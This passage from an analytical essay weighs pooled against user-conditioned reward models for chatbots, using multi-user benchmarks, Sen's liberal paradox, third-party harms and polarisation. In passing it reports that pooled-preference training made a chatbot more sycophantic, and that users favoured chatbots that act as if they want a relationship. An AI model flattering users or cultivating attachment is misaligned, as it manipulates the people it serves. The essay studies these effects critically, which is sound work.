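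Meetings were the hardest task. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models the same participants and constraints but let a single organiser speak for everyone, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Since the scheduling problem was the same, this suggests that much of the difficulty lies in keeping track of separate people. The exact success rates are less reliable, because language models played the users, and using a weaker model to play them lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

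The formula contains weights, but the benchmark doesn't test whether assistants can choose them well. Rank settles conflicts between instructions, a list determines who may see confidential information, and everyone has equal weight in meetings. Yang and colleagues leave cases without such fixed rules to future research. They also warn against treating seniority as the right principle for real organisations, since that could reinforce existing inequalities of power.

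Where the rules are fixed, ordinary software can enforce them. In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) built a system that works out each user's permissions and priority before the language model writes anything. It then generates a separate reply for each user, without showing the model the other users' conversations, and checks every reply before sending it. In tests with four models on the first two tasks of Muses-Bench, no reply revealed protected information to an unauthorised user. The share of authorised requests that succeeded rose from 60% to 99% with a DeepSeek model, and accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 31% to 78% with a GPT model.

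The perfect privacy score may overstate how well the system protects private information, because the final check and the test use the same list of sensitive terms. The check blocks any reply to an unauthorised user that contains a listed term, and the test counts a leak when a reply contains one. A reply that conveyed the same information in other words could pass both. Even without the final check, the privacy scores were between 93% and nearly 100%. The larger limitation is that Fan and colleagues didn't test the meeting task. Separate replies can stop one user's messages from influencing another's answer, but everyone in a meeting still has to accept the same time.

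### Keeping individual preferences visible

A pooled reward model would give the household one score per plan. If A scored highest, nobody could tell from the scores that it was the worst plan for two people, or that C would have won a vote. With separate scores for each person, the household can see both facts and can change the rule for combining them without collecting new data or retraining the model.

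The same applies to larger groups. Freedman points out that an auditor can see how each juror ranked the answers and trace how the voting rule turned those rankings into a decision. Gordon and colleagues' system can also find the smallest change in a jury's make-up that would reverse its verdict. If swapping one juror is enough, the developer might want to ask real people before relying on the result.

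A team could use individual scores to decide when it needs to discuss which draft to use. If adding the scores, taking a vote and favoring the worst-off member all lead to the same draft, the assistant can go ahead. If these rules lead to different drafts, the assistant can show them to the team and explain who would lose out under each. The team still has to decide which rule is right, but only when the choice of rule changes the result.

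Visible preferences can also embarrass people. An employee may not want a manager to learn that the model predicts the employee will dislike the manager's plan, and the results from Yang and colleagues give little reason to rely on a language model alone to keep such information private. The assistant could show only totals, but in a team of two, each person can work out the other's score by subtracting their own.

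The predictions may also be wrong, and it is easy to ask a small group what they want. Three people can vote on a holiday in less time than it takes to correct a model's predictions of what they like. Predicted preferences are more useful when an assistant makes dozens of small choices a day for the same group, or when a decision affects too many people to consult.

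## Effects on other people and limits that apply to every user

Suppose a restaurant served a user cold food, and the user asks a chatbot to write an angry online review. The user would enjoy a version that falsely accuses the restaurant of giving them food poisoning. If the accusation benefits the user by 3 and harms the owner by 10, a conditioned reward model that predicts this user perfectly will score the false review higher than an honest one. Collecting more of the user's choices wouldn't help, because the owner's loss affects those choices only as far as the user cares about it.

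Conditioning in effect gives each user the final say over the answers they receive. The case for this assumed that an answer affects only the person who receives it. When other people also have preferences about the answer, giving users the final say can conflict with unanimity, one of the least controversial of Arrow's conditions.

### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts with decisions that should be a person's own. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would rather see white ones. Sen says the same about sleeping on your back or your belly. By Sen's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states it, no aggregation rule can combine Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain and unanimity with these two:

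- The result contains no cycle.
- At least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. Whichever of the two that person prefers, the result places it higher, whatever anyone else thinks (minimal liberalism).

The theorem doesn't require independence of irrelevant alternatives, so giving that up offers no way out.

Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that many people considered obscene, and two possible readers:

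| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd likes the idea of Prude having to read it, so both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". Suppose that any preference they share is kept in the group's ranking, and that each man has the final say over whether he reads the book himself. Lewd prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude prefers that nobody read it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Their shared preference puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", so the ranking is a cycle and every option ranks below another.

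The conflict can still occur with chatbot answers, even though what one user reads doesn't limit what another can read. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that the two men's choices aren't independent, since at most one of them can read the single copy of the book, and contrasts this with a model in which each person's choices alter only that person's own world. Chatbot answers are closer to the second case.

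Suppose that Ana and Ben support opposing parties and both ask a chatbot about an election. It can give each of them a balanced answer or one that favours their own side. Each gains 1 from reading a partisan answer and loses 3 if the other reads one:

| Ana's answer | Ben's answer | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Partisan | Balanced | 1 | −3 |
| Balanced | Partisan | −3 | 1 |
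| Partisan | Partisan | −2 | −2 |

Ana prefers a partisan answer for herself whatever Ben reads, and Ben prefers one for himself whatever Ana reads. A model conditioned on each user therefore gives them both partisan answers, although both would prefer that each got a balanced one. This doesn't produce a cycle, because the system never ranks the four possible combinations of answers. It follows each user's preference about their own answer and so violates unanimity.

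### Mishra's application to feedback training

Mishra applies Sen's theorem to RLHF with two raters and three possible outputs about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. Rater A ranks "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. Rater B ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. Mishra lets each rater decide the order of one pair, which puts "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated".

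These rankings don't produce the contradiction Mishra describes. The raters agree only in preferring "complicated" to "fascist", which fits the other results. To get Sen's cycle with A's ranking unchanged, B would have to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last, which makes no sense for someone who objects to calling the party fascist.

The theorem doesn't depend on this example, but a shared model's output about a party reaches every user, so it is hardly a private matter for one rater. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) makes a similar point about state surveillance. Letting people choose their own wallpaper is sensible, but applying Sen's condition to surveillance would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some part of a policy that affects everybody. Mishra's other example, a student who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist,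 is closer to a private matter.

Mishra concludes that a model trained democratically for everyone will always violate some users' private preferences, and recommends separate models for specific tasks and groups. But Sen's theorem shows only that a conflict arises for some preference profiles. If all users cared only about their own answers, a system that gave each user a separate answer could satisfy everyone. The theorem also applies to separate models, since they would give Ana and Ben the two partisan answers.

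### Which objections should count

Prude and Lewd's preferences cause a problem only because each man cares what the other reads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these preferences "meddlesome" and cites several proposals to restrict the theorem's domain to more tolerant ones. If we ignore what each man wants the other to read, Lewd reads the book, Prude doesn't, and the cycle disappears. Sen thought that individual freedom ultimately depends on people developing values that respect each other's privacy and personal choices.

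In an Econlib essay, Pedro Schwartz argues that preventing these conflicts takes institutions such as private property as well as good habits. If Lewd owned the only copy, he could sell it to Prude before reading it, and Prude could lock it away. The sale would happen only if both preferred it. Ana and Ben could similarly agree to read balanced answers, but millions of users can't negotiate with one another, and each would be tempted to break the agreement. Bargaining may also fail to remove the conflict in theory. Zamora Bonilla, writing on Mapping Ignorance, cites a 2019 proof by Chung that individual rights can conflict with unanimity even under more sophisticated assumptions than Sen's.

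Ignoring meddlesome preferences works well for matters of taste. If someone likes a sarcastic chatbot, a neighbour who disapproves of sarcasm loses nothing that should count. The restaurant owner's objection is different, because a false accusation can drive customers away. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes worse cases, such as a user who adapts a model to produce large numbers of misogynistic comments for internet forums, or to run a disinformation campaign tailored to its targets. Women who receive those comments are harmed by them, so their objections aren't meddlesome.

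Other cases are harder to classify. *A Model for the Capability Approach* describes a girl, Aditi, who walks to an ice cream shop while her mother worries about where she is. The worry is real, but it's unclear whether it should override Aditi's choice. Ana's objection to Ben's partisan answer is also ambiguous. If the answer only entertains him, her objection is meddlesome, but if it changes how he votes, the answer affects her too.

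### Reinforced opinions and uniform opinions

Kirk and colleagues warn that personalised models could reinforce people's existing views and divide society. Their evidence comes from studies of older technologies, which found that people saw less content from the other side in personalised social media feeds and that ideologically segregated networks were an important driver of political preferences in the 2016 American election. Gârbacea expects language models to have a stronger effect than recommender systems because they analyse and summarise information as well as selecting it. That is plausible, but people also use chatbots for many things unrelated to politics, so the effect may differ in size from that of news feeds.

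A small calculation shows what reinforcement would have to involve. Suppose that two people hold opinions of −2 and +2 on some question, and that each answer they read moves them a tenth of the way towards the opinion it expresses:

| Answers | Opinions afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both, at +0.5 | −1.75 and +1.85 | 3.6 |
| Matched to each person's opinion | −2 and +2 | 4.0 |
| More extreme than each person's opinion, at −3 and +3 | −2.1 and +2.1 | 4.2 |

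Matched answers leave the distance between the two people unchanged. They drift further apart only if the system gives them answers more extreme than their own views, which might happen if people choose answers that argue their side more forcefully than they would themselves. The shared answer brings them closer together but also moves their average towards +0.5, and with enough repetition both would end up at +0.5.

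Whether that is desirable depends on what the shared answer contains, and pooled training doesn't make that answer neutral. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which models with more RLHF training expressed more polarised views on issues such as gun rights and immigration, and leaned liberal. They also describe how a small number of people can determine what a model learns. Five contractors supplied half of one dataset, and about 20 workers supplied 80% of another.

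The main evidence that language models make opinions more alike is the essay study Gârbacea cites. It found nearly 70% more neutral essays, but that is a relative increase, so the share could have risen from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 85%. Gârbacea blames training on pooled preferences but cites no comparison with a personalised model. The cause may instead be that developers tell their models to stay neutral on contested questions.

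Conditioning a reward model on the user doesn't clearly lead to more or less flattery than pooling preferences. In the PRISM-X experiment, training on pooled preferences made a chatbot more sycophantic. A conditioned model could learn which compliments work on a particular user, but it could also learn that the user dislikes compliments.

It is too early to say, on this evidence, that either approach is safer for public debate. A more direct test would randomly assign people to a pooled chatbot, a conditioned one or none for several months, and measure their opinions before, during and some time after. If conditioning reinforces opinions, people in the conditioned group should become more extreme in their original direction. If pooling makes opinions more alike, the spread of opinions should shrink most in the pooled group.

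### Personalisation within bounds

Several researchers want to let answers vary between users within fixed limits. Kirk and colleagues would require the company that provides the model to block content that is probably illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. That company, or another that builds a product on the model, could add its own restrictions and requirements, such as having the chatbot present several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal. Users would decide the rest, but they couldn't undo a company's restrictions, and a company building on the model couldn't undo the provider's.

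Kirk and colleagues suggest that a rude or sarcastic chatbot may be acceptable but a racist or extremist one isn't. They also suggest that models could express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. But they leave open which principles determine where a restriction belongs, except that illegal content is always off limits. What counts as illegal differs between countries.

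Gârbacea goes further by sorting behaviours according to how much they may vary:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| May vary between users | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| May vary with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users, emotionally charged situations |
| Must stay the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties |

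The safeguards include telling users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct or delete it. Gârbacea also wants systems to maintain a minimum diversity of viewpoints even when this conflicts with users' preferences, and points out that many people would themselves prefer to avoid a filter bubble.

The test is again whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects other people. It gives a clear answer for the restaurant review, where the user can choose any tone but can't include a false accusation. It is less helpful for emphasis, which Gârbacea also allows to vary. Two answers about a vaccine can contain the same true statements, but one may start with rare side effects and the other with the lives the vaccine saves. If the order influences whether readers get vaccinated, it also affects the people they might infect.

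Gârbacea also wants limits on content that could harm the user to be the same for everyone. Effects on third parties can't justify these limits, so they need a separate argument, perhaps that people sometimes like what is bad for them. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, an early research chatbot, included one against building a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues mention this rule alongside reports of people falling in love with commercial chatbots. The participants in PRISM-X favored chatbots that acted as if they wanted a relationship, so a reward model fitted to such choices would reward behavior that a rule like Sparrow's is meant to prevent.

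### Published rules and public input

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), which sets out the rules its models should follow, promises users as much freedom to customise the assistant as is safe and feasible. It distinguishes root-level rules from defaults, which users and developers (people who build products on OpenAI's models) can override. Most of the document consists of guidelines that can be overridden, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each rule and instruction has a level of authority and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, for instance, the safety rule takes priority.

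OpenAI's Model Spec resembles the proposal by Kirk and colleagues, with OpenAI at the top, then the developer, then the user. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the first version placed some rules above the whole chain of command, while the revised version makes them part of it. Whoever controls the top level can therefore change all the others, so users have the final say only within limits that the company sets.

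Some companies have asked the public for its views. In October 2023, Anthropic published *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project on aligning a language model with public input. OpenAI's CoVal project, described earlier, also collected the public's views, but its researchers found no single correct way to combine them. Public input gives a company much better information about what people want, but the company still has to decide whom to ask and what to do when people disagree.

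Conditioned reward models could help with this step. Kirk and colleagues describe a system that writes statements meant to win broad agreement on moral and political questions. It predicts how each participant would rate a possible statement, then combines the predictions into one score using a formula called a welfare function. A company could draft its limits the same way, but the choice of formula could decide which draft wins, as it did for the household choosing a holiday.

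### Choosing one boundary for everyone

We can write personalisation within bounds as a rule for choosing an answer:

choose the answer y in A(x) with the highest r(x, y, u)

Here A(x) is the set of permitted answers to prompt x. The score depends on the user context u, but the permitted set doesn't. In the restaurant example, A(x) excludes the false accusation, and the user gets the angriest accurate review. Fixed limits are also easier to test than personalised scores, because an auditor can send the same forbidden request with a thousand user profiles and check that the model never complies.

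The developer no longer has to decide whether everybody should get direct answers or careful caveats. But A(x) is the same for all users, so people who disagree about it need a collective decision. Suppose that three people rank rules for how far a chatbot may adapt its political views to the user:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all | Within company limits | Freely |
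| 2 | Within company limits | Freely | Not at all |
| 3 | Freely | Not at all | Within company limits |

Person 3 wants complete freedom, but would rather ban political adaptation than trust a company to decide which views are acceptable. Among these three people, majorities prefer no adaptation to company limits, company limits to free adaptation, and free adaptation to none. This is the same kind of majority cycle as the one among the people who ranked answers A, B and C. The options run from strict to loose, so without people like person 3, preferences would be single-peaked and a majority vote could produce a clear winner.

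Putting each limit to a separate yes-or-no vote avoids cycles, but voters can reject every proposal even when they would all be better off if every proposal passed. Suppose that three people vote on whether chatbots may use crude humour, take a religious perspective or write violent fiction. Each person wants a different one of these, gains 3 if the rules permit it, and loses 1 for each of the other two that the rules permit. Every proposal fails by 2 votes to 1, so everyone ends up with 0. If the rules permitted all three, everyone would end up with 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

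Permitting all three without a vote is the right answer if those losses of 1 are mere disapproval of what other people read, but not if violent fiction encourages some readers to hurt people. Someone has to decide which description fits before deciding whose preferences count, and developers may decide differently. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues noted that the far-right platform Gab wanted to train a "Christian" language model. Users who dislike one company's limits can go to another, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available model without such limits. This gives users more choice, but the restaurant owner has no say in which chatbot the reviewer uses.
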